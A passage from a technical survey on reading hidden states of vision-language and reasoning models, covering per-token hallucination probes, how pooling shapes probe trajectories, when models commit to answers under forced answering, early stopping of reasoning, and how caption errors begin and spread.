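$$\Lambda_k = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \log \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

The method classifies a response as truthful if its log odds add up to zero or more. Suppose the first three readings are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. Their log odds are 0.41, 0.41 and −0.85, so the total is −0.04 and the method classifies the response as a hallucination. Adding log odds assumes that each token provides independent evidence, but neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so the total tends to overstate how certain the classification is.

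The team compared MTRE with a linear probe on the first token only, using the same responses from four models, most of them with 7 billion parameters. These are the average AUROCs:

| What the detector has to predict | First token | First ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a question is deceptive (MAD-Bench) | 0.961 | 0.952 |
| Whether a request is unsafe (MM-SafetyBench) | 0.964 | 0.962 |
| Whether a count of overlapping circles is right | 0.871 | 0.924 |
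| Whether a count of overlapping triangles is right | 0.845 | 0.913 |
| Whether a count of line crossings is right | 0.888 | 0.896 |
| Whether a MathVista answer is right | 0.714 | 0.713 |
| Whether the model judges its own MathVista answer correctly | 0.736 | 0.790 |

The first two rows show no gain, which makes sense because whether a question is deceptive or unsafe depends only on the prompt and image. The larger gains come from tasks where the label depends on the model's reply. For example, if the reply begins "There are four circles", the first token gives little indication of the number.

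For the same reason, these gains are weak evidence that following a trajectory helps. A single reading at the word "four" might do as well as ten readings combined. The sum also ignores the order of the readings, so it cannot show how they change from one step to the next. MTRE's classifier is more elaborate than the linear probe, which alone could account for part of the improvement.

### A score for every token

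Researchers apply a probe at each output token to find which word is wrong. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) did this in text models with two probes. One was a linear probe that read only the current state, and the other took a weighted average of all states so far. For vision-language models, *HalLoc* (2025) trained one detector on the last hidden state at each token and another on the response text alone.

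Hidden states appear to carry more information than the model's confidence in a word. In *HalluWord* (2026), probes trained separately for each of five models averaged 91.9 on one measure of word-level detection, against 74.4 for token probability and 74.7 for prediction entropy. On a second measure the gap was smaller, 61.4 against 49.2 and 45.6, and for Qwen2.5-VL-3B the probe did worse than either confidence score. Unlike the confidence scores, which needed no training, the probes had the advantage of labelled examples.

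A more powerful probe can detect hallucinations better without giving better evidence about the model. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), an entry in a competition to detect hallucinated passages, started with a linear probe on the output tokens of Qwen3-VL. Replacing it with a two-layer network improved detection slightly, and letting the probe also read a compressed version of the hidden states at the visual tokens improved it a great deal. But a probe that reads the visual tokens can do its own comparison of the word and the picture, so a good score no longer shows that the model had detected a mismatch when it wrote the word.

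The same caution applies to *UniProbe* (Samuel, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, August 2026), the most elaborate of these detectors. It takes the hidden states from one layer and builds a graph that links each output token to the image patches, question tokens and earlier output tokens it attended to most. Three kinds of network then process the graph in turn: one passes information along the links, another works on the grid of image patches, and a third follows the order of the output tokens. A final linear layer gives each token a probability of being hallucinated.

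On POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is present, UniProbe reached an F1 score of 63.1, against 41.0 for the best earlier method. F1 combines how many hallucinations a detector finds with how many of its alarms are correct. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from tracking steps, because UniProbe also adds attention links and the layout of the image.

The standard version reads the finished response in both directions, so a token's score can depend on words the model wrote later and does not reliably show what was readable at that step. A streaming version uses only the text up to and including the current token. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software rejects the token and has the model choose another. This reduced hallucinated objects by up to 55% and made generation 6% slower. The streaming version still detects errors rather than predicting them,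 because the state it reads already includes the suspect word.

Hallucinated objects tend to come late in a description, so any probe that scores tokens one by one can do well just by learning to estimate each token's position. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, measured how strong this shortcut is in captions by six models. An object's position in the caption predicted hallucination with an average AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.813 for the best of five detectors based on internal signals.

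They then deleted the sentences before an object and recomputed the object's score. To separate the effect of position from that of content, they also replaced those sentences with uninformative text. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the main model they analysed, position accounted for about 93% of the drop in a score based on attention to the image, but only 20% of the drop in a score that compares a word's hidden state with those of the image patches. None of these detectors was a trained probe, which is even more likely to use position because training rewards any feature that correlates with the label.

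A probe that had learned only position would show the risk of hallucination rising through every caption, even those without errors, and this would look like a finding about the model. Zohrabi and colleagues try to prevent this by training their detector on balanced data, so that the internal signals cannot serve as proxies for facts about the caption such as position and repetition. They then correct for those facts separately.

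### How the readout shapes the trajectory

A probe that scores every token produces a time series. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) studied such series in seven reasoning models on text-only tasks. Their probes were small nonlinear networks trained to detect harmful content or mathematical errors. They ran the probes at every token of the written reasoning to predict whether the final response would be harmful or wrong.

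The shape of the series depends heavily on how the probe combines the current token with earlier ones. Let $z_i$ be the vector that the probe computes from the hidden state at token $i$. Three common readouts at step $t$ are

$$z_t, \qquad m_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} z_i, \qquad c_t = \max_{1 \le i \le t} z_i$$

where the maximum applies to each number in the vector separately. The first uses only the newest token. In this study, its probability moved by 0.26 on average between neighbouring tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging gives a much smoother curve, but one that responds more and more slowly. Rewriting the average shows why:

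$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{z_t - m_{t-1}}{t}$$

By token 1,000, a new state moves the average by only a thousandth of the difference between them, so the average would change smoothly even if the hidden states jumped about at random.

A made-up feature in a text of 1,000 tokens could switch from 0 to 1 at token 501 and stay there, or it could be 1 at token 501 only.

| | Token 500 | Token 501 | Token 600 | Token 1,000 |
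|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change, newest token | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lasting change, average | 0 | 0.002 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Lasting change, maximum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brief spike, newest token | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brief spike, average | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Brief spike, maximum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average turns a sudden change into a slow drift and nearly erases the spike. The maximum makes the spike look permanent, though the probe's final score can still fall if a feature has a negative weight. A gradual curve is therefore not evidence that the model's state changed gradually, nor does a plateau show that the state persisted. Anyone trying to find when a change happened should also look at the unpooled readings.

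Pooling clearly improved the prediction of harmful responses, with an average AUROC of 0.925 for max pooling and 0.913 for mean pooling, against 0.720 for the last token alone. The team concludes that pooling is essential, but the size of the gap depends on the training data. It averages about 20 points across four kinds of training set, but is about 10 points in their published scores when the probes were trained on the model's own reasoning. The last-token probe therefore does worse partly because it is applied to tokens unlike those it was trained on.

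Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained a second classifier on features of the whole series, such as its mean, trend and final value, and how often it crosses its mean. They compared this classifier with the static probe, which pools the states into one prediction. In the 34 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data where the static probe scored below 0.70, the series features added 21.7 points on average.

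Some of those static scores were so low that a large gain was easy. On the Aegis safety benchmark, the static probe for Gemma-4-12B scored 0.307, well below chance, and reversing its ranking would have given 0.693. The series classifier reached 0.802 without training on that benchmark. For the five Qwen and Llama models on the WildGuardTest benchmark, where the static probe already worked well, the gain was between 0.5 and 2 points.

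The useful features for harmfulness mostly described where the series ended, which does not require following its path. For mathematical errors, measures of fluctuation mattered more. When the team held out one type of problem at a time, the average gain over the static probe was 6.3 points. This result is better evidence that movement over time contains information, although the gain did not carry over between two mathematics datasets for the Qwen and Llama models.

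### Movement through the layers

Instead of following one layer over time, a probe can follow the changes between layers. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, make the case for this in text-only models. They gave a model a question together with a right or wrong answer and recorded how much each layer changed the hidden state at every token:

$$d_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l+1)} - h_t^{(l)}$$

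They put these changes into one long sequence, layer by layer and token by token. A text of 20 tokens in a model with 32 layers gives 640 vectors. They then trained an LSTM, a network that reads sequences in order, to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. After training on a single dataset, it did better than linear probes on other datasets.

The team tried four simple measures of motion: the size of each change, its acceleration, its curvature and the total distance travelled. None predicted correctness consistently across datasets. These results give little support to the idea that correct reasoning follows a visibly smoother path.

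The argument for using changes is that they remove fixed content, such as the identity of the word, and leave only the processing. That is only partly true. Adding up the changes for one token gives

$$\sum_{l=0}^{L-1} d_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(L)} - h_t^{(0)}$$

so the sequence still determines the final state apart from the initial embedding, which depends only on the token. The changes themselves also depend on which word the layers are processing. The LSTM has access to nearly everything that a probe on the final state would have, along with every other layer and token. Its advantage may come from that extra material, or from being a more powerful classifier, and not from movement as such. Giving the same LSTM the raw states, and then the changes in shuffled order, would help to separate these explanations.

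### Does a trajectory beat a single state?

Even if a probe can estimate the risk before the first token, later readings can add information by showing where in the answer the error is, which a single score for the whole answer cannot do. Whether they also improve the prediction depends partly on how the software chooses words.

With greedy decoding, the prompt and image determine the entire answer, so later states contain no information that was not already implicit in the stored states of the prompt. Later states can still make that information much easier to read, because a small probe cannot carry out the computation that the model has yet to do. With random sampling, each sampled word adds new information. If a prompt leads to a hallucination in half of its sampled answers, a probe that reads only the prompt gives every answer the same score and cannot tell which ones contain a hallucination.

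Researchers could test this by sampling 20 answers to each prompt and calculating the AUROC within each prompt instead of across prompts. A probe applied before the first token would score exactly 0.5, and any improvement at later steps would have to come from what happened during generation.

Existing comparisons are less conclusive. MTRE and the first-token probe used the same models and responses, and the extra tokens helped on some tasks but not others. Miyazato and colleagues compared their probes, which average over all output tokens, with an earlier method that reads only the last one. On the same three models and two benchmarks, their best single-layer probe beat the earlier method in five of six cases, but lost in five of six without the compression step. The result depends more on how they prepared the states than on how many tokens they included.

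On text-only tasks, pooled readings predicted harmful responses better than the last token did, and the prediction improved as the probe read more of the reasoning. For mathematical errors, the classifier came close to its best score after the first 5% of the reasoning. Such an early signal might only reflect how hard the problem is. The answers a model gives when its reasoning is interrupted are a different kind of evidence about when it has settled on an answer.

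There is no matched comparison of HALP with a detector that scores every token. HALP, which reads the prompt, scores 0.92 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while Miyazato and colleagues report 0.87 for reading the same model's answers. These scores do not show that reading the prompt is better, because the model got about 6% of the questions wrong in the HALP study and 84% in the other, so the two detection tasks were very different. UniProbe's F1 scores are not comparable either, since they measure detection at a particular threshold and for individual tokens.

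Even if a classifier that reads many steps outperforms one that reads a single step in a matched comparison, the order of the steps may not matter. A classifier given 100 readings may do better because one of them falls on the crucial word. Showing that order matters requires a comparison with the same readings in random order.

### What hidden states add to the output

These scores all measure how well a probe does by itself, but anyone using a model can also see the question, the answer and often the word probabilities. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, October 2026) measured how much hidden states add to that information. It tested two text models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on two cybersecurity tasks. One was multiple choice. In the other, which was open-ended, the model had to recall the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness,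 and an answer counted as an error if it contained a number that does not exist.

The output-only baseline combined five sources: the answer itself, its length and format, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation such as word probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. The researchers fitted a classifier to each source and a further one to combine their scores. Then they added the score of a linear probe and measured the change:

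$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}(\text{output} + \text{hidden states}) - \mathrm{AUROC}(\text{output})$$

| | Output only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open-ended | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, open-ended | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8221 | 0.8292 | 0.8498 | 0.0277 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

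A different way of reading Qwen's hidden states raised its open-ended gain to 0.0043. The best gains were therefore about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice, even though the probes by themselves did much better on the open-ended task. On that task, the catalogue number alone predicted Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.944 for the probe. Most of what the probe could detect was already visible in the answer, so its high AUROC is not strong evidence of internal knowledge.

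The gains are also small because a baseline of 0.989 leaves only 0.011 to gain. All the gains in the table are between 14% and 17% of the remaining distance to 1, so hidden states did contain some additional information on both tasks. The baseline also required several answers to the same question, whereas a probe needs only one. When Li and colleagues removed the generation signals, hidden states added more, although the combined detector became less accurate. A probe can therefore be useful as a replacement for repeated sampling, which takes more compute, even if combining the two adds little.

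The study used one layer and one summary of the hidden states for each answer, so it did not test whether a trajectory would add more. It also does not show how large the gain would be for vision-language models. But it does show that an AUROC alone can't establish how much a probe contributes. Without a baseline, an AUROC of 0.93 could reflect a large contribution from hidden states or almost none. For HALP, a comparable baseline would include the question, the type of picture and the model's answer. For a detector that scores every token, it would include the word, its probability and its position in the text.

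## When the answer is settled

Researchers can also find out where a model stands partway through its reasoning by cutting the text off and making the model answer at once. Such forced answers, like probes, are meant to show when a model "has" its answer, but that can mean four different things:

- **Decodable:** a probe can read the correct answer from the hidden state.
- **Usable:** the model gives the correct answer if researchers stop it at that point.
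- **Preferred:** the model gives this answer, right or wrong, more probability than any other.
- **Committed:** the preferred answer stays the same from this step to the end.

If $\hat y_t$ is the preferred answer after step $t$ and $T$ is the last step, commitment happens at

$$c = \min\{\,t : \hat y_s = \hat y_T \ \text{for all } s \ge t\,\}$$

In this imagined run, the question has four options and the correct one is C.

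| Step | Probe reads | Forced answer | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reasoning yet) | A | A | 0.20 |
| 1 | C | A | 0.30 |
| 2 | C | C | 0.45 |
| 3 | C | B | 0.35 |
| 4 | C | C | 0.60 |
| 5 | C | C | 0.90 |

The model ranks A highest at step 0. C becomes decodable at step 1 and usable at step 2, but the model's answer settles on C only at step 4, the commitment step. Researchers can identify this step only after the run ends, because any later step could change the answer. Runs that end on a wrong answer also have a commitment step.

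*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found this kind of gap in text models doing arithmetic. When forced to answer right after the prompt, the models were often correct. Their forced answers then got worse as they reasoned, and they mostly settled on a stable answer near the end. The paper concludes that a diagnostic could elicit the answer before the model had settled on it.

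### Confidence after each reasoning step

In April 2026, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues used forced answers to track 18 vision-language models, 12 instruction-tuned and 6 reasoning-trained. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams), PhyX (physics) and ScienceQA (school science) in at most five short reasoning steps. The team recorded the probability of the correct letter after each step and sorted the runs by whether the final answer was right.

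The probability of the correct answer rose in runs that ended correctly and fell in runs that ended incorrectly. In the incorrect runs, the probability of the wrong answer the model eventually chose stayed high or rose. The two groups of runs diverged early, and the team concludes that the first steps largely determine the answer and later steps reinforce it.

However, curves sorted by final correctness must separate by the end, because the last reading largely decides which group a run belongs to. They can also start to separate immediately without the early steps being special. Suppose confidence changes by an independent random amount at each step, and $X_t$ is the total change after $t$ steps. Every step contributes the same share of the final total on average, so

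$$\mathbb{E}[X_t \mid X_T] = \frac{t}{T}\,X_T$$

After one step out of five, the groups are a fifth as far apart as they will be at the end, which is what we would expect if every step contributed equally. Only a larger gap would indicate that early steps contribute more than later ones. A gap at step 0 may just reflect that one group has easier questions.

Confidence can also rise without better evidence. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a vision-language model answered 200 MathVista questions, then reasoned further and answered again with its earlier text still in its input. After one such round, its confidence was close to certainty. On another benchmark, reasoning that mentioned the predicted answer more often tended to make the model more confident, even when the answer was wrong.

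### How early models commit

Commitment is a better measure here because it does not require sorting the runs. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues measured it for four 8-billion-parameter models, this time without limiting the number of reasoning steps. The table gives the average step at which each model committed to an answer.

| Model | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, instruction-tuned | 1.30 | 1.94 |
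| Qwen3-VL, reasoning-trained | 4.78 | 2.90 |
| InternVL3.5, instruction-tuned | 0.94 | 1.42 |
| InternVL3.5, reasoning-trained | 2.00 | 2.31 |

Commitment is the step after which a model's answer no longer changes. For right answers, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL had a median commitment step of 0, so at least half of them were settled before it wrote anything. The reasoning-trained version had a median of 6 for right answers but only 1 for wrong ones. Its early commitments were therefore more likely to be mistakes, and its right answers usually took some reasoning. The team adds that later reasoning rarely changes an answer once the model has stabilised, but this follows from the definition of commitment.

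One of the team's examples shows how abruptly a model can commit to an answer. Two lines cross, angle 1 is 50°, and angle 2 is directly opposite, so it is also 50°. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning-trained Qwen model gave the right answer when forced to answer without reasoning. Its first reasoning step only noted that the problem involved two intersecting lines, but from then on its forced answer was 130°. The mistaken claim that the two angles add up to 180° came two steps later, so it can't have caused the switch. Either the model was already heading for the mistake, or the two options were so close that a neutral sentence was enough to change its answer.

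Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B settled on its wrong answers later. They scored the options at five points in the reasoning. The wrong option had taken a lasting lead by the midpoint in only 33.8% of the errors. They also report that, averaged over all errors, the wrong option led from the first quarter onwards, but the lead at that point was only 0.285 to 0.266.

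Even a committed answer can change while the written reasoning stays the same. Pan and colleagues kept the text fixed and shifted some of the model's attention from the text to relevant image patches while it wrote its final answer. This corrected between 7.2% and 17.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1.4% to 3.4% of its right answers wrong.

### What reasoning fixes and what it breaks

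Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also plotted the accuracy of forced answers against how much of its reasoning the model was allowed to keep. On MathVerse, these truncation curves rose steadily for reasoning-trained models and changed little for instruction-tuned ones. On ScienceQA, most models were accurate from the start, and their accuracy stayed level.

A level curve can hide changes that cancel out, with reasoning correcting some answers and spoiling others. The team therefore defines the net gain from reasoning as

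$$\text{net gain} = \frac{\text{wrong answers fixed}}{\text{answers that started wrong}} - \frac{\text{right answers broken}}{\text{answers that started right}}$$

Suppose 60 of 100 answers start wrong and reasoning fixes 18 of them, while 40 start right and reasoning breaks 4. The net gain is 18/60 − 4/40 = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. Accuracy rises 14 points, from 40% to 54%. The two measures differ because net gain gives both groups equal weight regardless of their size.

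The team's counts for Qwen3-VL-8B on 436 MathVerse problems show how much this matters. The full-text version states the whole problem in the prompt, and the image-only version gives the question only in the picture.

| Model and version | Started right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Net gain | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, full text | 272 | 96 of 164 | 30 of 272 | 0.475 | +15.1 points |
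| Instruction-tuned, image only | 153 | 146 of 283 | 47 of 153 | 0.209 | +22.7 points |
| Reasoning-trained, full text | 127 | 185 of 309 | 5 of 127 | 0.559 | +41.3 points |
| Reasoning-trained, image only | 108 | 162 of 328 | 16 of 108 | 0.346 | +33.5 points |

The team writes that instruction-tuned models benefit most when the whole problem is in the image. For this model, that is true of accuracy but not of net gain, which falls by more than half because reasoning changes many more of the right answers to wrong ones.

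In the full-text version, the two models fixed their wrong answers at almost the same rate, 59% and 60%. They differed mainly in their accuracy before reasoning, which was 62% for the instruction-tuned model and only 29% for the reasoning-trained model, when guessing would give about 25%. Much of the contrast between the two kinds of training therefore depends on whether a forced answer at step 0 is a fair measure of accuracy before reasoning.

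### Forcing an answer

The model may have more information than its 29% score suggests. Reasoning training taught it to write at length before answering, and it may rarely have been asked for an immediate letter during that training. Its first answers were certainly not all random guesses, since 96% of the right ones stayed right, while only 60% of the wrong ones became right. With random guesses, both groups would have ended up right about equally often.

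The wording of the prompt can also change the result greatly. In *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, Li, Qiu and Xu (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer 4,241 ScienceQA questions. When they read the answer letter immediately after the question, accuracy was 80.8%. When they added "Let me think step by step." after the question and read the next token, accuracy fell to 45.5%. The model still chose the first option 93.5% of the time when they shuffled the contents of the options.

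A linear probe trained on hidden states from prompts with the same ending still recovered the answer for 78.9% of the questions. When the model was free to write out its reasoning first, its accuracy was 75.2%. The answer could thus be decoded at a step where it was often not usable, probably because the model was about to write an explanation and its ranking of the answer letters at that position no longer reflected the answer it had computed.

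The size of the effect depends on the wording, the benchmark and the model. Ending the prompt with just "Reasoning:" lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. The full sentence lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 54 points on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, but lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's by only 3 points on ScienceQA questions with images. On the benchmark MMBench, Qwen's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.1%.

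Sánchez Villegas and colleagues probably avoided the worst of this problem by ending their prompts with "Answer:", which worked well in Li and colleagues' tests. However, those tests did not include reasoning-trained models interrupted mid-thought. Repeating the forced answers with several wordings and shuffled options would show how much the commitment step depends on the prompt.

Even with good wording, a forced answer shows only what the model would answer if it had to stop at that point. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this for text models in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, where they call the phrase that elicits the answer "itself a soft intervention". Without that phrase, the model might have continued to compare the options.

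### Combining several visual judgements

To see what reasoning adds, researchers need a task that models do badly on without it. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026) built one from simple visual judgements in *From Perception to Integration* and tested two Qwen3.5 and two Gemma-4 models. These models have a setting that turns reasoning off, so their direct answers are less artificial than those forced from a model that always reasons.

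Four component tasks each test one judgement on drawn scenes. The Composite task combines them by asking which side of a divider has more red circles. Each side contains 8 to 12 partly hidden red or blue shapes. The table gives the average accuracy of the four models without reasoning.

| Task | Accuracy (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the colour of a marked object | 99.1 | 25 |
| Judging where one object lies relative to another | 96.7 | 25 |
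| Deciding which side has more dots | 80.9 | 50 |
| Recognising a partly hidden shape | 77.9 | 25 |
| Composite | 58.6 | 50 |

The models average close to 90% on the component tasks, and Xu and colleagues conclude that they can make the individual judgements but have trouble combining them. Accumulated errors could also explain much of the gap, because the Composite task depends heavily on the two weakest skills and requires the model to recognise 16 to 24 shapes instead of one. Running the task with fully visible shapes would help distinguish the two explanations.

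### Changing one thing in the picture

The Composite pictures come in counterfactual pairs. Both pictures in a pair have the same shapes in the same places, but the colours are assigned differently so that the side with more red circles switches. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both pictures correctly. A model that always answers "left" is right on 50% of the pictures but gets no credit for any pair.

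| Average of four models | Pictures right (%) | Pairs right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 58.6 | 21.0 |
| With reasoning | 75.5 | 61.8 |
| Gain | 16.9 points | 40.8 points |

The correct answers within a pair are opposites, so a model that gets exactly one picture right has given the same answer to both. Without reasoning, this happened in about 2 × (58.6 − 21.0) = 75% of pairs. Direct answers usually stayed the same despite the change that reversed the correct answer, which is why reasoning improved the pair score much more than ordinary accuracy.

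These scores also include unfinished runs. Of 800 reasoning runs, 133 reached the length limit before producing an answer. If those were scored as wrong, about 91% of the completed runs were right. For Gemma-4-12B, accuracy on single pictures fell from 57.5% to 54.5% with reasoning, but 42% of its reasoning runs were unfinished and about 94% of the others were right.

Xu and colleagues also used pairs for activation patching on the component tasks, with reasoning turned off. At a chosen layer, they replaced the visual tokens' states for one picture, the receiver, with those for the other, the donor. If $s(y_d)$ and $s(y_r)$ are the scores of the donor's and the receiver's correct answers, the quantity of interest is the margin $m = s(y_d) - s(y_r)$. As a control, they used a donor from a different pair with the same correct answer as the receiver. The effect of the replacement is

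$$\Delta = 100\,\big[\Pr(m_{\text{matched}} > m_{\text{before}}) - \Pr(m_{\text{control}} > m_{\text{before}})\big]$$

In early and middle layers, the matched states moved the scores towards the donor's answer more often than the control states did. At the last layer tested, this advantage was no longer consistent, even though a probe could still decode some task labels from the visual tokens in late layers.

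This is unsurprising because the model answers from the last text position. Once attention has carried the image information there, it is too late to affect the answer by changing the visual tokens, even though they still hold the information.

The measure $\Delta$ counts how often the scores move, regardless of how far, so a tiny shift counts as much as a reversal. Three of the four tasks had only 18 to 25 usable pairs per model. The team did not replace any states during reasoning, so the experiment provides no evidence of how the Composite answer forms.

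### Five checkpoints

For the Composite task, Xu and colleagues instead applied a probe and a forced answer at five checkpoints: before reasoning, a third of the way through, two thirds through, at the last reasoning token, and just before the final choice. Neither method was consistently accurate before reasoning began. The accuracy of both rose as the models reasoned and was high for all four models by the last reasoning token. The forced answers improved earlier for the Qwen models and Gemma-4-12B than for the smaller Gemma-4-E4B.

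The analysis includes only pairs in which both runs finished with an answer. Nearly all finished runs were right, so the forced answers were bound to be accurate by the end. How early they improved is the informative part, but the checkpoints are a third of the text apart, so that timing can be estimated only roughly.

Xu and colleagues define answer readiness as the earliest tested point at which the shortened reasoning supports a correct answer. On a question with two options, random guessing would meet that condition at the first checkpoint half the time. Requiring the answer to stay correct at later checkpoints would rule out most of these lucky guesses.

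The probe results also have a weakness. The team probed one layer per model, chosen for how well it represented the answer before reasoning, when there was little for the probe to read. For Gemma-4-E4B, this was layer 1. A state that early in the network contains little beyond the current word and some of its context, so the probe may just have been picking up "left" or "right" from the written text.

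### Why some answers settle early and others late

Early commitment and a large gain from reasoning are compatible because the tasks and models differ. A model can settle on the right answer before reasoning only if a single pass through the network is enough to find it. This is often true on ScienceQA but rarely on the Composite task.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in two large text models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. On a benchmark of mainly recall questions, probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the beginning. On graduate-level science questions, both methods started near chance and improved gradually. Difficulty also depends on the model. On the recall questions, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

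Training also matters. On the visual puzzles of *VisRes Bench* (2025), open models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when their thinking mode was off, and clearly better when it was on. But in *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026), prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its average accuracy by only 1.1 points. Reasoning helped with inference but did little for spotting differences, judging 3D space or counting patterns, and sometimes made results worse. Counting is also central to the Composite task, so the type of task can't fully explain the difference. Another likely reason is that GPT-4o was only prompted to reason, while Xu and colleagues used models with a built-in reasoning mode.

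Training a model to reason does not always make it revise its answers more, though. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared text models on questions where reasoning tends to help little. Instruction-tuned models changed their first answer in 25% of cases, and models trained to reason by reinforcement learning in 24%. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning changed theirs in 65% of cases, but they had also started out much less certain. On the full-text MathVerse problems, by contrast, reasoning turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right in 44% of cases for the reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL-8B and 29% for the instruction-tuned one.

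The result can also depend on which runs are included. Scalena and colleagues located the sentence that most raised a text model's confidence. On average, it came near the middle of the reasoning, but its position varied widely between models. It came after 13–23% of the tokens for a Gemma-4 model and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. However, they had excluded every run in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and the right answer is available earliest in those runs. Their result is therefore compatible with that of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL, whose median for right answers was step 0.

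### Stopping early

If the answer is usable long before the model stops, much of the remaining text may be unnecessary. Xu and colleagues trained a linear detector to predict whether the model would be right if made to answer at that point. Its inputs are the current hidden state, the change since the previous check, and the length of the reasoning so far. The detector runs every 256 tokens, and the reasoning ends once its score passes a threshold.

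| Benchmark | Reasoning tokens, full | Reasoning tokens, stopped | Accuracy, full (%) | Accuracy, stopped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 1,650 | 345 | 61.7 | 64.8 |
| RealWorldQA (photographs) | 1,151 | 293 | 66.0 | 69.3 |

Early stopping reduced reasoning tokens by 79.1% and 74.5% and raised accuracy by 3.1 and 3.3 points. The accuracy gains came mainly from runs that would otherwise have run out of tokens before they finished reasoning. On MMStar, early stopping added 337 correct answers among those runs, but caused a net loss of 149 among the 5,251 runs in which the model would have finished reasoning by itself.

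It is also unclear how much the detector contributes. On MMStar, it stopped the two Qwen models at the first check on about 94% of questions, which is nearly the same as always stopping after 256 tokens. Xu and colleagues do not report how well that rule would do. Scalena and colleagues made a similar comparison for text models, and their probe kept more accuracy than cutting every run at a fixed percentage of its length.

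Early stopping also assumes that the model has reached an answer. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Think Once*, point out that small vision-language models often loop or drift without reaching one, so a forced answer is only a guess. Their method has the model answer directly a few times and reason only if those answers do not settle the question. If a probe detects signs that the reasoning is failing, the software discards the reasoning and collects more direct answers.

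On the mathematics benchmark MathVision, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-2B from 40.1% with ordinary reasoning to 57.3%. A majority vote among eight direct answers already reached 54.5%, so most of the improvement did not require monitoring the reasoning.

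## Where hallucinations begin and how they spread

Interrupting a model can show when it settled on a wrong answer, but not what went wrong. An error may begin at one word, follow from an earlier error in the text, or come from a bad inference about things the model described correctly. Suppose a photograph shows a red bus at a stop, with three people waiting to its left, two to its right, and no bicycle.

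| Kind of error | Caption | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | "A red bus stands next to a bicycle." | Everything before "bicycle" is right. |
| Inherited | "A red bus stands next to a bicycle, whose rider is wearing a helmet." | The rider and the helmet follow from the false bicycle. |
| Inference | "Three people wait on the left and two on the right, so six are waiting." | Both counts are right, but the total is wrong. |

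A researcher can tell these apart by editing the text and letting the model continue. If changing "bicycle" to "bench" gets rid of the helmet, the model inherited that error. If the model still writes "six" after the researcher has supplied both correct counts, the fault is in the inference. For a later error $y$, an image $v$, the original text $c$ and a corrected text $c'$, the inherited part is

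$$\Delta = P(y \mid v, c) - P(y \mid v, c')$$

If the model mentions a helmet in 30% of its continuations after "bicycle" and in 2% after "bench", $\Delta$ is 0.28. A dark or crowded picture could cause both early and late errors, so finding more late errors in captions with an early one doesn't show that the early error caused them.

### Where errors cluster

The usual account is that errors rise with response length because uncertainty builds up as the model writes. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tested this on 500 photographs with LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4. They gave each object mentioned a position score, its place in the response divided by the response's length. As expected, hallucinated objects became more frequent towards the end.

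Zheng and colleagues then changed the context in two separate tests. In one, they cropped each picture to a central square with about a third of the original area. In the other, they put two true sentences about the picture into the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier in the response, and the more true description the prompt contained, the earlier they appeared. The researchers conclude that the length of the response itself is not the cause. In their view, a model that has described all the objects it recognises keeps going and adds objects that are merely plausible.

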